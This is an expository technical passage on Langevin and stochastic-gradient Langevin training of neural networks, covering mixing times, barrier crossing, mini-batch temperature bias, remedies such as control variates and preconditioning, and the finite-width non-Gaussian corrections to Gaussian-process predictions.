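In linear networks the kernels are proportional, so the mean prediction doesn't change during the slow phase. But the variance shrinks if σ_w is smaller than σ₀ and grows if it is larger. The output also loses its correlation with the starting function, with time constant σ_w²/T. In noise-free training that correlation never vanishes. In the ReLU example without noise, the correlation between a network's output at 30° before and after training is 0.40, however long the training lasts.

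Individual hidden units also keep changing during the slow phase, long after the loss has settled. Avidan and colleagues tracked the hidden layer of a ReLU network at equilibrium and split its dominant activity pattern into one component across the training images and another across the units. The component across images stayed stable, while the component across units decorrelated over a time of order 1/T. The network maintains its output because a weak gradient keeps realigning the readout weights with the drifting hidden weights. If the gradient stops acting while weight decay and noise continue, the average output decays to zero. When the readout weights were frozen and only the hidden weights drifted, the network could still separate handwritten 0s from 1s, which differ in the overall strength of the activity they cause, but its accuracy at separating 4s from 9s fell to chance.

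### Why the order of the limits matters

Noise-free training looks like the special case T = 0 of noisy training, but the long-run result at T = 0 isn't the limit of the long-run results at small T. For an infinitely wide network with a fixed prior variance,

lim_{t→∞} lim_{T→0} ⟨f(x; t)⟩ = Θ₀ · Θ⁻¹y

lim_{T→0} lim_{t→∞} ⟨f(x; t)⟩ = k₀ · K⁻¹y.

In the ReLU example these are 0.393 and 0.399. If the noise goes to zero before the training time goes to infinity, the slow phase never happens, because it takes time proportional to 1/T. In the two-weight example, the unconstrained weight keeps its starting value at T = 0, so its variance across runs stays at σ₀². At any positive temperature, the variance eventually becomes σ_w².

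*Phase Transitions in Attention* describes another way the limits can differ. It keeps the weight decay constant as the noise goes to zero, so the energy generally has distinct minima instead of a flat region, and the posterior concentrates on the lowest one. Gradient flow can get stuck in a higher local minimum, which breaks ergodicity, whereas at any T > 0 the noise eventually carries the weights out.

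In the paper's experiments, training without noise sometimes got trapped at a higher loss. The task was to copy each symbol in a sequence from the position before it, using a single attention layer. For each amount of training data, the researchers trained ten networks with Adam, an ordinary optimiser, without injected noise. With linear attention, the runs split into two clusters, one with a clearly higher loss. With softmax attention, the standard kind, every run reached the global minimum. The paper reports Adam results only for the runs that reached the lower loss. These runs matched the theory closely, although they were selected by loss and not by agreement with the theory. The match shows where noise-free training ends up when it isn't trapped, but not how often it gets trapped.

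The noisy runs in the same paper are also weak evidence about escape. Each started where the Adam training had stopped and ran with Langevin noise for at most 15,000 passes through the data. The result of a run of limited length depends on where it starts, and a run that starts in the right valley will agree with the posterior even if the noise could not have found that valley.

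## How long must training run before the equality holds?

The equality between noisy training and Gaussian process regression holds in the limit of infinite training time. With noise and weight decay, averages over a run converge to the right values, because the noise can carry the weights anywhere and the share of time they spend in each region tends to that region's Gibbs probability. This property, called ergodicity, does not determine how long a run must be. The usual measure is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the distribution of the weights over many runs stays within some fixed small distance of the Gibbs distribution. Depending on the energy, it can be a few hundred steps or longer than any feasible run.

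### The cost of hills

Let D(t) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Gibbs distribution p* to the distribution p of the weights at time t. The Fokker-Planck equation gives

dD/dt = −T ∫ p |∇ log(p/p*)|² dw,

so D never rises. The standard guarantee of convergence is a log-Sobolev inequality, which states that the integral is at least 2ρD for every distribution p, where the constant ρ depends on the energy and the temperature. It follows that D(t) ≤ D(0) e^{−2ρTt}.

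For a single parabolic valley of curvature k, ρ = k/T, so the temperature cancels out of the bound on D. The one-weight example worked earlier has curvature 5, so D falls at least as fast as e^{−10t} at any temperature.

A second valley changes this. Take a toy model with one weight and two input features,

f(x; w) = w²x₁ + wx₂,

and one training example, the input (√2, 0) with target √2. The loss is (w² − 1)², and suppose the weight decay is too weak to matter. The energy then has valleys at w = 1 and w = −1, with a hill of height 1 between them. Suppose every run starts in the right-hand valley and settles there. Within that valley p has the same shape as p*, so ∇ log(p/p*) is zero except near the top of the hill, where the runs almost never are. The integral is therefore minute, of order e^{−1/T}, although D is still log 2 ≈ 0.69. The constant ρ can be no larger than their ratio allows,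 so it shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls.

Kramers's formula, a standard approximation from physics, gives the average time to cross the hill as 1.11 e^{1/T}:

| Temperature | Average crossing time | Steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 165 | 16,500 |
| 0.1 | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| 0.05 | 540 million | 54 billion |

Proofs that Langevin dynamics finds good weights have mostly relied on constants such as the log-Sobolev constant. Tsipory and colleagues describe the best-known proof, by Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky in 2017, whose convergence rate worsens exponentially in 1/T, where T is the temperature. In the worst case, the log-Sobolev constant also worsens exponentially in the number of weights. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this, because the 2017 proof's bound on the loss at equilibrium is useless unless 1/T exceeds the number of weights.

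Suzuki's *Generalization bound of globally optimal non-convex neural network training* proves a convergence rate that does not depend on the network's width. The proof replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty that grows steadily from one direction of weight space to the next, so all but a few directions stay tightly confined. This changes the prior, and the guaranteed rate can still be exponentially small in 1/T.

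### Only the outputs have to settle

These times are for the weights. A prediction can settle sooner, because a hill between two valleys delays it only if the valleys give different predictions. In the toy model, the output at the input (1, 0) is w², which is the same in both valleys. It settles as fast as the weight settles within one valley, in a time of about 0.125, whereas at T = 0.1 the weight needs a time of 24,000 to change sign. The output at (0, 1) is w, which differs between the valleys. Its Bayesian average is zero by symmetry, but a run of length 1,000 would almost certainly give a value close to 1 or −1.

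Naveh and colleagues rely on a weak condition they call ergodicity in the mean. As a run gets longer, the mean squared difference between the time average of the output at x₀ and its average over all runs must go to zero. They concede that this is hard to prove for a non-convex loss and offer evidence instead.

Part of the evidence is the autocorrelation time, roughly how long a quantity takes to become unrelated to its earlier values. In a network with one hidden layer, it was considerably shorter for the outputs than for the weights of either layer. A short measured time doesn't imply ergodicity, because it is only a lower bound on the true one. In the toy model at T = 0.1, a run of length 1,000 would never reach the other valley, so it would give an autocorrelation time of about 0.125 for the weight, when the true figure is above 10,000.

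They also trained 500 networks of width 200, averaged the outputs across all the runs and over time windows of different lengths, and found that the variance of these averages fell in inverse proportion to the window length, as expected if outputs far apart in time are nearly uncorrelated. This rules out slow drift, but not the possibility that some runs were stuck permanently in valleys with different outputs. Those runs would have shifted every window's average by the same amount, so the variance would have fallen the same way.

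The length of the runs is more reassuring. Naveh and colleagues trained their fully connected networks for two million steps, and the loss levelled off after about 10,000. With a decay of 0.05 on the hidden weights and a step size of 0.001, the influence of the starting value on a hidden weight that the data don't constrain fades over 1/(0.001 × 0.05) = 20,000 steps, a hundredth of the run. Naveh and colleagues regard the accuracy of their predictions for the trained networks as the strongest evidence, which a later section examines.

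A wide network should also have few hills in the loss that could trap a run, because it has many more weights than training examples, and each example imposes only one constraint. Naveh and colleagues trained on 110 examples, so a network with 16 input features and 500 hidden units has 8,500 weights, or about 77 per constraint. They cite findings that low-loss weights in such networks form connected regions instead of isolated minima. A run can then reach new functions by moving within these regions, without climbing. They acknowledge that this argument is heuristic. It makes trapping unlikely but can't rule it out for a particular network and data set.

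### When extra weights cost no time

For some models, we can describe exactly how the function changes under Langevin dynamics without referring to the weights. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' *On Equivalences between Weight and Function-Space Langevin Dynamics* examines when this is possible.

The simplest case is a model that is linear in its weights. Let f be the list of outputs at the inputs of interest, with f = Aw for some matrix A. Multiplying the Langevin equation by A gives

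df = −Θ ∇L(f) dt − γf dt + √(2T) A dB, where Θ = AAᵀ.

The noise term has covariance 2TΘ dt, where Θ is the model's tangent kernel. Only f and Θ appear in the equation, so two models with the same Θ produce functions that evolve in statistically identical ways, even if the models have very different numbers of weights. The equation describes Langevin dynamics in function space, with the kernel as preconditioner.

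The equation also shows that, in a linear model, outputs at the training inputs settle quickly, at rates set by the eigenvalues of Θ. The loss doesn't act on the part of a test output that the training outputs don't determine, so that part relaxes at the rate γ. This is the slow phase described in the previous section, and it lasts about σ_w²/T. With σ_w² = 1 and T = 0.05, that is 20, compared with 540 million for the two valleys.

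Wang and colleagues extend the result to a simplified network, f(x) = Σᵢ sin(θᵢx), with positive weights θᵢ. With ten units, relabelling the units gives 3.6 million copies of each function. Each copy lies in its own region of weight space, one for each ordering of the weights, and within a region different weights give different functions. Under technical conditions, they prove that a run that moves freely between regions produces the same functions as a run that is reflected at the boundary of its starting region. The copies therefore don't increase the time the function needs to converge. The proof doesn't rule out loss barriers between different functions within one region.

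They then simulated ordinary networks with widths from 20 to 500 on regression problems with one input feature. They used a version of Langevin dynamics that accepts or rejects each step to remove the error from finite step size. With step size proportional to one over the width, the distribution of outputs approached the posterior at a similar rate per step at every width. The problems had only three or seven training points, and the reference posterior for the numerical comparison was an estimate.

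### A bound that does not slow down as the noise fades

Tsipory and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant. They study deep networks of finite width with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, trained by Langevin dynamics on half the mean squared error. They choose the weight decay so that the initial weights are drawn from the prior p₀, which makes the Gibbs distribution p* = e^{−L/T} p₀/Z.

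The argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, here the fact that the divergence from the Gibbs distribution never rises. Write D(p‖q) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q. The definition of p* gives

D(p_t‖p₀) = D(p_t‖p*) − D(p₀‖p*) + (E₀[L] − E_t[L])/T,

where E₀ and E_t are averages over the runs at the start and at time t. The first two terms together are at most zero, and the loss is never negative, so

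D(p_t‖p₀) ≤ E₀[L]/T

at all times. However long training lasts, the distribution of the weights stays within a fixed divergence of where it began, although an individual run may travel far. More noise makes the bound tighter.

This version comes from earlier work by Harel and colleagues. Tsipory and colleagues sharpen it into an inequality for the average of any non-negative quantity φ:

E_t[φ] ≤ (E₀[e^{2(α−1)L/T}])^{1/(2α)} · (E₀[φ^{α/(α−1)}])^{(α−1)/α}, for any α > 1.

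The right side depends only on the starting distribution. For example, suppose the starting loss is always 0.5, T = 0.1 and α = 2, and let φ be 1 if some bad event happens and 0 otherwise. If the event has a one-in-a-million chance at the start, it has at most a 1.2% chance at any later time.

The next step is to follow the average loss. It changes at the rate

dE[L]/dt = E[−‖∇L‖² + T∇²L − ∇L · Γw],

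where Γ holds the decay of each weight. The gradient lowers the loss, the noise tends to raise it, and weight decay can do either. For the squared loss, ‖∇L‖² is at least 2λL/n, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network's tangent kernel on the training inputs. As long as λ stays large, the loss falls exponentially until the other two terms balance the descent.

At the start of training, λ exceeds a constant times the network's width N, except with probability about exp(−cN/(n ln n)), where c is a constant. The change-of-measure inequality extends this to all later times. When T is small, α has to be close to 1 to keep the first factor from becoming too large, which in effect raises the small probability to the power T. The result, exp(−cNT/(n ln n)), is still tiny only if N is much larger than n/T, which is why the width condition is needed.

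The resulting theorem requires T to be at most of order 1/n, and N to be at least of order n/T, up to logarithms. Then at every time t,

E[L(t)] ≤ (E[L(0)] − L∞) e^{−cNt/n} + L∞.

The temperature doesn't appear in the decay rate. For one hidden layer and undivided outputs, the floor L∞ is of order nT plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. For this loss, nT equals the assumed noise variance σ², so the bound on the loss levels off at about the noise level. For deeper networks the bound is looser, with a floor of order n²T.

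The required widths are very large. With 1,000 examples and a target loss of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with one hidden layer needs T = 10⁻⁴ and ten million units, and a deeper network needs T = 10⁻⁷ and ten billion units per layer. Tsipory and colleagues think the width requirement for deep networks can be tightened.

Many earlier proofs worked only because the weights stayed near their starting values, where the network is nearly linear in its weights. To test whether the later proof implicitly relies on this too, a network with one hidden layer was trained with noise at σ² = 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01, and without noise. If the network stayed linear, its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, would keep its direction. In the noisy runs, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its starting direction. The loss levelled off at a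 value proportional to T, as predicted.

The theorem bounds the training loss but does not prove convergence to the posterior. In the toy model, the loss is the same in both valleys, and a run that stays in one reaches the loss floor as fast as a run that visits both. Test outputs can also still depend on the starting weights when the loss is low, as they do in the slow phase.

The second law also sets a minimum time. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues, 2023) calculates it by dividing the squared Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions of the weights by the free energy the run uses up, which is T times the fall in D. For the one-weight example, starting from its prior, the minimum is 1.59/4.20 ≈ 0.38, about twice the mean's relaxation time of 0.2. For linear regression with far more weights than examples, the minimum tends to zero because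 the distribution of the weights hardly has to move. If the noise goes to zero first, the minimum stays positive, so the order of the two limits matters.

### Which limit comes first

The previous section showed that, for a fixed data set and a positive temperature, the average output converges to k₀ · (K + TI)⁻¹y whether the running time or the width goes to infinity first.

This agreement offers a way around the mixing time. An infinitely wide network comes close to the Bayesian answer after a few multiples of σ_w²/T. If a finite network is wide enough to follow the infinite one for that long, the two have nearly the same average output by then, even if the finite network's weights would need far longer to explore every valley of the loss. We still have to bound the gap between the two networks after a time t.

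The usual bounds get worse with time because two nearby trajectories can separate exponentially. The standard argument uses Grönwall's inequality and gives a squared error of order e^{ct}/N for some constant c. If c = 1 and the width N is one million, this bound is informative only up to t ≈ 14. Suzuki likewise states that the standard analysis of mean-field networks, whose outputs are divided by N instead of √N, needs a width exponential in the training time.

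Training without noise allows better bounds. In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) compare a network with one hidden layer of width N, trained by gradient flow, to the Gaussian process that describes the infinitely wide network. Their bound on the squared Wasserstein distance has a main term of order (log N)/N and a second term that grows with training time as t⁸ but shrinks as a high power of 1/N. The second term comes from rare starting weights for which the tangent kernel is nearly singular. The bound therefore stays useful for training times that grow as any fixed power of the width, but not for times exponential in it. They don't know whether the t⁸ growth is real or an artifact of the proof. A similar bound for noisy training would be enough, because σ_w²/T doesn't depend on the width.

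*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) removes the time dependence for noiseless mean-field networks. The force that drives finite and infinite networks apart is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. If the infinite network's loss falls faster than 1/t², the total of this force over all time is finite, and the outputs stay close forever. The weights may still drift apart without limit, so here too the guarantee covers only the function. The argument doesn't carry over directly to constant noise, which keeps the loss above a floor and makes the total infinite. With noise, a different proof based on a log-Sobolev inequality shows that the two networks stay close at all times, but Glasgow and Bruna observe that the exponential factor then often reappears in the running time.

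The discussion above assumes a fixed data set. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* treats a harder case, in which the width grows in proportion to the input dimension and the number of examples grows in proportion to the square of that dimension. It takes all three to infinity before taking the training time to infinity. With a fixed penalty on the weights, the long-run distribution of the noisy dynamics recovers the end point of gradient flow as T goes to zero, and concentrates on global minima. Removing the noise before or after the long run therefore gives the same result, unlike in the unpenalised training of the previous section. The derivation depends on simplifying assumptions about the long-time behaviour, which the paper supports with simulations but does not prove.

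## What do mini-batches and finite steps change?

The results so far assume that every step uses the gradient on the whole data set and that the steps are vanishingly small. Practical runs use mini-batches and finite steps, and both make the weights scatter more than they should, as if the temperature were higher than the user set it. The excess from finite steps alone is usually small, but mini-batches can make it very large.

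### The algorithm

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, as Welling and Teh defined it, replaces the full gradient with an estimate from b randomly chosen examples. Write ℓᵢ = ½(f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)² for the loss on example i. At step t the update is

w ← w − ηₜ [(n/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w) + γw] + √(2ηₜT) ξ,

where the sum runs over the batch. The factor n/b makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches is the full gradient. In full, the algorithm is:

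1. Choose T, γ, the batch size b and a schedule of decreasing step sizes, and draw the starting weights.
2. Draw a fresh random batch of b examples.
3. Sum the loss gradients over the batch, multiply by n/b and add γw.
4. Move the weights by −ηₜ times the result.
5. Add an independent Gaussian number with variance 2ηₜT to each weight.
6. After an initial stretch, record the output f(x₀; w), multiplied by ηₜ.
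7. Return to step 2. At the end, divide the sum of the recorded values by the sum of their step sizes.

The weighting in steps 6 and 7 corrects for the shrinking step size. Late in the run the parameters hardly change from one update to the next, so a plain average would count the end of the run too heavily.

Welling and Teh took their two conditions on the step sizes from stochastic optimisation:

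Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞.

A schedule such as ηₜ = a(c + t)^(−κ) satisfies both conditions if ½ < κ ≤ 1. The first condition lets the weights travel any distance from their starting point. The second limits the mini-batch noise. If the gradient estimate has variance s², each step adds mini-batch noise with variance ηₜ²s² and injected noise with variance 2ηₜT. Summed over infinitely many steps, the mini-batch variance is finite, while the injected variance is infinite.

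At each step, the ratio of the mini-batch noise variance to the injected noise variance is ηs²/(2T). Early on, when η is large, mini-batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Once the ratio is well below one, it behaves like Langevin dynamics, and Welling and Teh advise collecting samples only from then on. In their simplest test, they fitted a model with two parameters to 100 data points, using batches of one example and 10,000 passes through the data. The run showed both phases and accurately recovered both peaks of the posterior.

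### A constant step runs too hot

Most users keep the step size constant, because a run with shrinking steps explores ever more slowly. The resulting error has an exact formula when the energy is quadratic. Take one weight with energy U(w) = ½λw², where λ is the curvature, and a gradient estimate λw + sζ, where ζ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. One step is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηsζ + √(2ηT) ξ.

As in the earlier calculation for the model f = wx, the variance V at equilibrium is the same before and after a step:

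V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s² + 2ηT.

Solving for V gives

V = (T + ηs²/2) / (λ(1 − ηλ/2)).

The correct variance is T/λ. The denominator contains the error from finite steps, which is present even with full gradients, and the term ηs²/2 is the extra temperature from mini-batches. With λ = 1, T = 0.01, η = 0.1 and s² = 1, the variance is 0.063 instead of 0.01, so the sampler's effective temperature is about six times too high. Finite steps alone would have made it only 5% too high.

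| Step size η | Variance relative to T/λ, full gradient | Variance relative to T/λ, mini-batches | Steps to forget the start, 1/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 1.001 | 1.1 | 500 |
| 0.0002 | 1.0001 | 1.01 | 5,000 |

The average weight is still correct, because both kinds of noise average to zero and the gradient of a quadratic energy is linear. A linear model's average prediction therefore stays correct with mini-batches, even when its spread is badly wrong. In a neural network the energy isn't quadratic, so excess spread also shifts the average. For small V, the average weight is displaced from the minimum by about −U‴V/(2λ), where U‴ is the third derivative of the energy at the minimum. A V six times too large makes this displacement six times too large.

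### How fast the error shrinks

Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) proved in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* that the weighted average converges to the posterior average if the step sizes shrink to zero and have an infinite sum. The second condition, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, is unnecessary.

Teh and colleagues also worked out how fast the steps should shrink. After m steps of size t^(−κ), the random error is of order m^(−(1−κ)/2), because the total simulated time grows as m^(1−κ). The bias from finite steps is of order m^(−κ) when κ is below ½. Shrinking the steps more slowly reduces the random error but increases the bias, and both are of order m^(−1/3) at the best value, κ = 1/3. This schedule violates Welling and Teh's second condition. Ordinary sampling methods have an error of order m^(−1/2), so cutting the error tenfold takes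 100 times as many steps, compared with 1,000 times as many for SGLD. Teh and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the shrinking steps, not to the mini-batches. Their simulations on a Gaussian model with 100 data points confirmed that the error falls fastest near κ = 1/3.

The proof requires an energy that reliably pulls the weights back towards the centre and gradients that grow at most linearly with distance. Teh and colleagues note that their analysis typically doesn't apply to high-dimensional or multi-peaked posteriors, such as those of neural networks.

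For constant steps, *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the long-run distribution and the posterior. The bound is of order η if the fourth moment of the gradient noise is finite, and of order √η if only the variance is finite. The slower rate does occur in an example where the gradient noise is zero on most steps, with rare, very large spikes. This noise has the same variance as milder noise, so the formula for V doesn't change, but its distribution has a different shape. With a spike probability of 10⁻⁸, the distance shrinks roughly as √η until the steps become very small, and only then in proportion to η. In practice, a few examples with enormous gradients could have a similar effect. This theorem too assumes an energy with a single valley, curved upwards in every direction.

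### A larger data set makes it worse

With a fixed batch size, the variance of the gradient estimate grows as the square of the number of examples. The simplest possible model shows the consequence. Let f = w for every input, so that training estimates the average of n targets. Suppose the targets have variance 1 and T = 1, and the weight decay is negligible. The curvature is n, and the posterior variance is 1/n. With batches of 10, s² = n²/10. A common choice of step size is inversely proportional to n, say η = 0.1/n. The formula then gives

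| Examples n | Posterior variance | SGLD variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0054 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0053 | 5,300 |

More data should sharpen the posterior, but the sampler's spread stops shrinking at about 0.005. *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) proves this effect in general for energies with a single valley. With steps proportional to 1/n, the long-run distribution of SGLD approaches that of plain stochastic gradient descent as n grows. For linear regression with one weight, the paper shows that SGLD's long-run distribution stays a fixed distance from the posterior. In a simulated logistic regression with up to 100,000 examples, the distance between the average weights and the posterior's peak shrank as 1/n for full-gradient Langevin dynamics but levelled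 off for SGLD.

Smaller steps fix the problem, but mini-batches then no longer reduce the computation. In the example above, keeping the mini-batch error at 10% requires η = 0.2b/n². At b examples per step, the starting point stops mattering after 5n/b steps, or five passes through the data. Full-gradient Langevin dynamics with a 10% error from finite steps also needs five passes. Welling and Teh estimated that crossing the posterior takes on the order of one pass, and they concluded that the method is not a complete solution. Brosse and colleagues report that plain SGLD needs as much computation as the full-gradient method at a given accuracy, and they cite *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) for a similar result on the mean squared error.

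Mini-batches help at the start of a run. In a logistic regression with three weights and 1,000 examples, Teh and colleagues found SGLD more accurate than a full-gradient sampler during the first few passes through the data.

### Remedies

**Control variates** reduce the gradient noise directly. Find weights ŵ near the minimum and compute the full gradient there once. At each later step, use the batch only to estimate how much the gradient has changed since ŵ:

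∇L(w) ≈ ∇L(ŵ) + (n/b) Σ [∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ)].

In the averaging example, each bracket equals w − ŵ, the same for every data point, so the noise disappears. On a data set about forest cover, Brosse and colleagues measured gradient noise that grew in proportion to n with this correction and to n² without it. They prove that, once ŵ is known, the number of gradient evaluations needed for an accuracy of order 1/√n doesn't grow with n.

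This works when the weights stay close to ŵ. In a wide network they don't, because the injected noise keeps redrawing the weights that the data don't constrain. Once w no longer resembles ŵ, an example's gradients at w and ŵ have little in common, and subtracting one from the other removes little noise or even adds some. Some methods refresh ŵ during the run, but when Brosse and colleagues wrote, these had been analyzed in detail in Wasserstein distance only for energies with a single valley.

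**Adjusting the injected noise** means reducing it to account for the mini-batch noise. In the one-weight example, injecting noise with variance 2ηT − η²s² instead of 2ηT gives the correct temperature, up to the small error from finite steps. This is possible only if η is below 2T/s², which is 0.02 at the settings above. At η = 0.1, the mini-batch noise alone is too strong.

With many weights, the mini-batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so correcting for it requires a matrix. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring multiplies the gradient by a preconditioner proportional to the inverse of the total noise covariance. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) show in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that this choice is optimal for an energy that is quadratic near its minimum. Preconditioning with a matrix that ignores the gradient noise, as Welling and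 Teh originally proposed, evens out the curvature so that the run mixes faster, but the mini-batch noise remains.

**A Metropolis correction** exactly removes the error from finite steps. The algorithm treats each Langevin step as a proposal, which it accepts or rejects. To decide, it compares the energies before and after the step, and the probabilities of the forward and reverse moves. This requires computing the energy on the whole data set, which mini-batches are meant to avoid. Welling and Teh skip the test because the rejection rate approaches zero as the step size does.

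**Symmetric mini-batch splitting** goes through all the batches of a shuffled data set once, then through the same batches in reverse order. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024) apply it to a version of Langevin dynamics in which the weights have momentum, in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. Because the forward and backward sweeps are symmetric, their leading errors cancel, and the bias is of order η² instead of η. Halving the step therefore divides the bias by four. The proof again requires a single valley. On three image data sets, including chest X-rays, networks sampled this way around a trained solution gave better-calibrated probabilities than standard training did.

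### Tests on networks

Measuring a sampler's error in a neural network requires a known answer. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses deep linear networks, which have no activation function, because one can compute their local learning coefficient exactly. This coefficient describes the size of the low-loss region around a minimum. It is half the number of weights at an ordinary quadratic minimum, and smaller where many directions leave the loss unchanged. Researchers estimate it from the average rise in the energy during a short SGLD run, divided by the temperature. For a quadratic energy, a sampler running at six times the intended temperature gives an estimate six times the true value.

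The benchmark's networks range from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Samplers that rescale each weight's step, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, estimated the coefficient more accurately than the other variants. The rescaling changes as the weights move, so in theory these samplers need an extra drift term to be exact. Their accuracy suggests that in networks of this size, an unsuitable step size for some weights causes more error than a slightly wrong long-run distribution.

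Typical settings are far from the theory. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small transformers, used eight runs of 4,000 steps with a constant step size of 0.00005 and batches of 1,024. The researchers discarded the first 2,500 steps and chose the settings partly by inspecting plots of the loss. A weak pull of strength 0.01 kept the weights near the trained solution. In Welling and Teh's convention, a weight that the data don't constrain takes about four million steps to settle under a pull that weak, a thousand times the length of the run. The loss can level off long before that, which may be enough for estimating the learning coefficient. It wouldn't be enough for estimating a posterior mean at new inputs, because that also depends on the unconstrained weights.

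### Taking the injected noise away

Without the injected noise, the update is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, and the mini-batches are the only source of randomness. Their noise is very different from the noise in the Langevin equation. The gradient on example i is

gᵢ = (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w),

and for batches drawn with replacement the covariance of the gradient estimate is

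C(w) = (n²/b) [average of gᵢgᵢᵀ − ḡḡᵀ],

where ḡ is the average of the gᵢ.

The mini-batch noise depends on the weights, because each gᵢ is proportional to the error on its example, and it vanishes at weights that fit every target exactly. It also depends on direction, since it is a combination of only n gradients. A network with far more weights than examples gets no mini-batch noise in most directions, although the noisy directions change as the weights move.

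In the two-weight example with the single training input (2, 0), the second weight gets no gradient noise, so weight decay shrinks it to zero. Under the posterior it would keep its prior variance of 0.5. In the ReLU network used for the prediction by hand, each hidden unit's decay penalty exceeds any reduction in loss the unit can provide. This is true for the full gradient and even for a batch of one example. If the steps are small enough, the network therefore ends up outputting 0 at every input.

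### When SGD can stand in for the sampler

Mandt and colleagues identify the conditions under which SGD with a constant step size does approximate a posterior. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance C is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small and that the energy is quadratic. If A is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ satisfies

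AΣ + ΣA = ηC.

The posterior covariance TA⁻¹ solves this equation only if C = (2T/η)I, which requires the noise to have equal strength in every direction. With one weight, this always holds at the temperature T = ηs²/2. In the earlier example, SGD with η = 0.02 and no injected noise gives very nearly the right variance for T = 0.01.

With several weights, the gradient noise usually differs between directions. In linear regression with noisy targets, C is roughly proportional to A near the minimum, because inputs that make the loss steep also make the gradients vary. Substituting C = cA into the equation gives Σ = (ηc/2)I, so SGD has the same variance in every direction, regardless of curvature. If two weights have curvatures 100 and 1, and T = 1, their posterior variances are 0.01 and 1. Mandt and colleagues derive the step size that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from SGD's distribution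 to the posterior. In this example, that step size gives both weights a variance of about 0.02, which is twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and one fiftieth of it in the flat direction.

Multiplying the gradient by 2TC⁻¹ makes SGD sample the exact posterior under the same assumptions. For a network with a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries, so in practice one would keep only its diagonal. The derivation also requires C to have full rank, which is impossible when a network has more weights than examples. Mandt and colleagues point out that adding a little artificial noise of equal strength in all directions would restore full rank, which moves the method back towards SGLD. Their theory predicted the measured spread of SGD well in a linear regression on wine-quality data, with few weights and many examples.

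If C varies with the weights, the long-run distribution generally stops being Gaussian even around a quadratic minimum. For one weight, setting the probability current to zero gives

p(w) ∝ (1/s²(w)) exp(−(2/η) ∫ U′(w)/s²(w) dw).

With constant s² this is the Gibbs distribution at temperature ηs²/2. In linear regression, however, part of the gradient noise grows with the distance from the minimum. If s² = 1 + κw² and U = ½λw², the result is

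p(w) ∝ (1 + κw²)^(−1 − λ/(ηκ)),

whose tails fall only as a power of w. SGD then visits distant weights far more often than any Gibbs distribution for this energy would allow. With several weights there may not even be a balance at each point. Unless C and A have the same principal directions, a steady current of probability circulates around the minimum, and detailed balance fails.

Researchers often use the approximation outside these conditions. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study networks that first memorise their training data and much later abruptly begin to generalise. They cite Mandt and colleagues to justify a Bayesian view of SGD. But that derivation covers only the area around one minimum, not moves between two. The memorising and generalising solutions also both have almost zero training loss,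 where mini-batch noise nearly vanishes. Cullen and colleagues use the Bayesian theory only to rank the solutions, and they study the timing of the switch by experiment.

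## How far does a finite network depart from the infinite one?

Noisy training with full gradients, small steps and a long enough run samples the network's exact posterior, whatever its width. The regression formula can then fail only because the outputs of a finite network with random weights are not quite Gaussian. In a wide network this departure is of order 1/N, and one can calculate how much it shifts the average prediction.

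### The fourth cumulant

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The second cumulant is the variance. For a variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is the average fourth power minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive when extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian with the same variance.

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum of N independent terms aⱼφ(hⱼ), each of typical size 1/√N. Cumulants of independent terms add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its fourth cumulant by c⁴. Each term therefore has a fourth cumulant of order 1/N², and the output has one of order 1/N. Likewise, the output's sixth cumulant is of order 1/N². The odd cumulants vanish because aⱼ and −aⱼ are equally likely. To order 1/N, the network's prior therefore differs from a Gaussian process only in its fourth cumulant.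 For the ReLU network with output variance 1, this cumulant is 15/N, the excess kurtosis calculated earlier.

For several inputs, the fourth cumulant becomes a function of four of them. Write φᵢ for a hidden unit's output at input xᵢ. With the factor 1/N taken out, Naveh and colleagues give

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = C_w² [Cov(φ₁φ₂, φ₃φ₄) + Cov(φ₁φ₃, φ₂φ₄) + Cov(φ₁φ₄, φ₂φ₃)].

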